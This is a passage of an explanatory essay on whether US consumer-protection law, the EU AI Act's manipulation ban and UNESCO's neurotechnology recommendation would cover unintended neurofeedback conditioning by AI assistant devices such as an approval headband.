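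Furnari and colleagues worry about neurofeedback because it can be precise, covert and persistent, and may become widely accessible through cheaper devices. In the United States, they see the most promise in two existing bodies of law. The first lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The commission ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million because the store in its game Fortnite made accidental purchases too easy. The second lets courts void an agreement for undue influence if one party unfairly persuaded another that it dominated or had a relationship of trust with.

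The FTC's definition of unfairness does not mention intent, so accidental conditioning could qualify. Showing an injury is harder, because a user who has been trained to like ready meals wants them and is unlikely to complain, unlike a Fortnite player who buys something by accident. Furnari and colleagues therefore prefer prevention to lawsuits. They suggest dropping the relationship requirement when technology exerts the influence. US disclosure laws mostly cover paid election advertising, so they offer little help.

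The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025 (Chaudhuri, 2025, *Playing with the Brain*). The ban covers subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter II*). It applies only if the technique distorts behavior by impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

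The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which gives the official explanation of the ban, states that machine–brain interfaces could facilitate such manipulation because they allow more control over the stimuli a person receives. Controlling stimuli is not quite the same as rewarding brain activity, but the recital also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist, and harms that accumulate over time. It exempts lawful medical treatment, such as rehabilitation with the patient's explicit consent.

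Unintended conditioning might fall under the ban, but only in serious cases. The Act covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the recital says a company need not intend significant harm. An accident is hard to describe as "purposefully manipulative", though, so a regulator would probably have to treat it as a subliminal technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's guidelines interpret such techniques as covert influence outside conscious awareness, and also require a causal link. Conditioning could be covert even if the user knows about the headband, but it is unclear whether an unplanned side effect counts as a technique that the system "deploys". The harm must also be significant, which a few extra desserts would hardly be, although months of them might be for someone with diabetes.

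The recital makes some allowance for unforeseeable factors outside the system and beyond the company's control. But an assistant's own rewards are part of the system, and researchers have published on their possible effects, so a manufacturer might struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects companies to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation. It also treats emotion recognition systems for private use as high-risk products, a category that could include an approval headband even if no ban applied.

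The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the new bans, which cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. According to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment kept every rule already in force, including the ban on manipulation, but delayed the duties for many high-risk uses by 16 months.

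In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a legally non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, people should be free to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and their consent must be free and informed. Under the recommendation, governments should prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems "for manipulative purposes" and restrict its use for nudging. UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz also called for transparency and redress in an interview with UN News (2025).

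The phrase "for manipulative purposes" seems to exclude unintended conditioning. The limits on nudging could cover it, depending on how governments write them. Under the recommendation, everyone involved in neurotechnology should also anticipate and address potential harms, which would include unintended conditioning, but governments decide whether to make that a legal duty.
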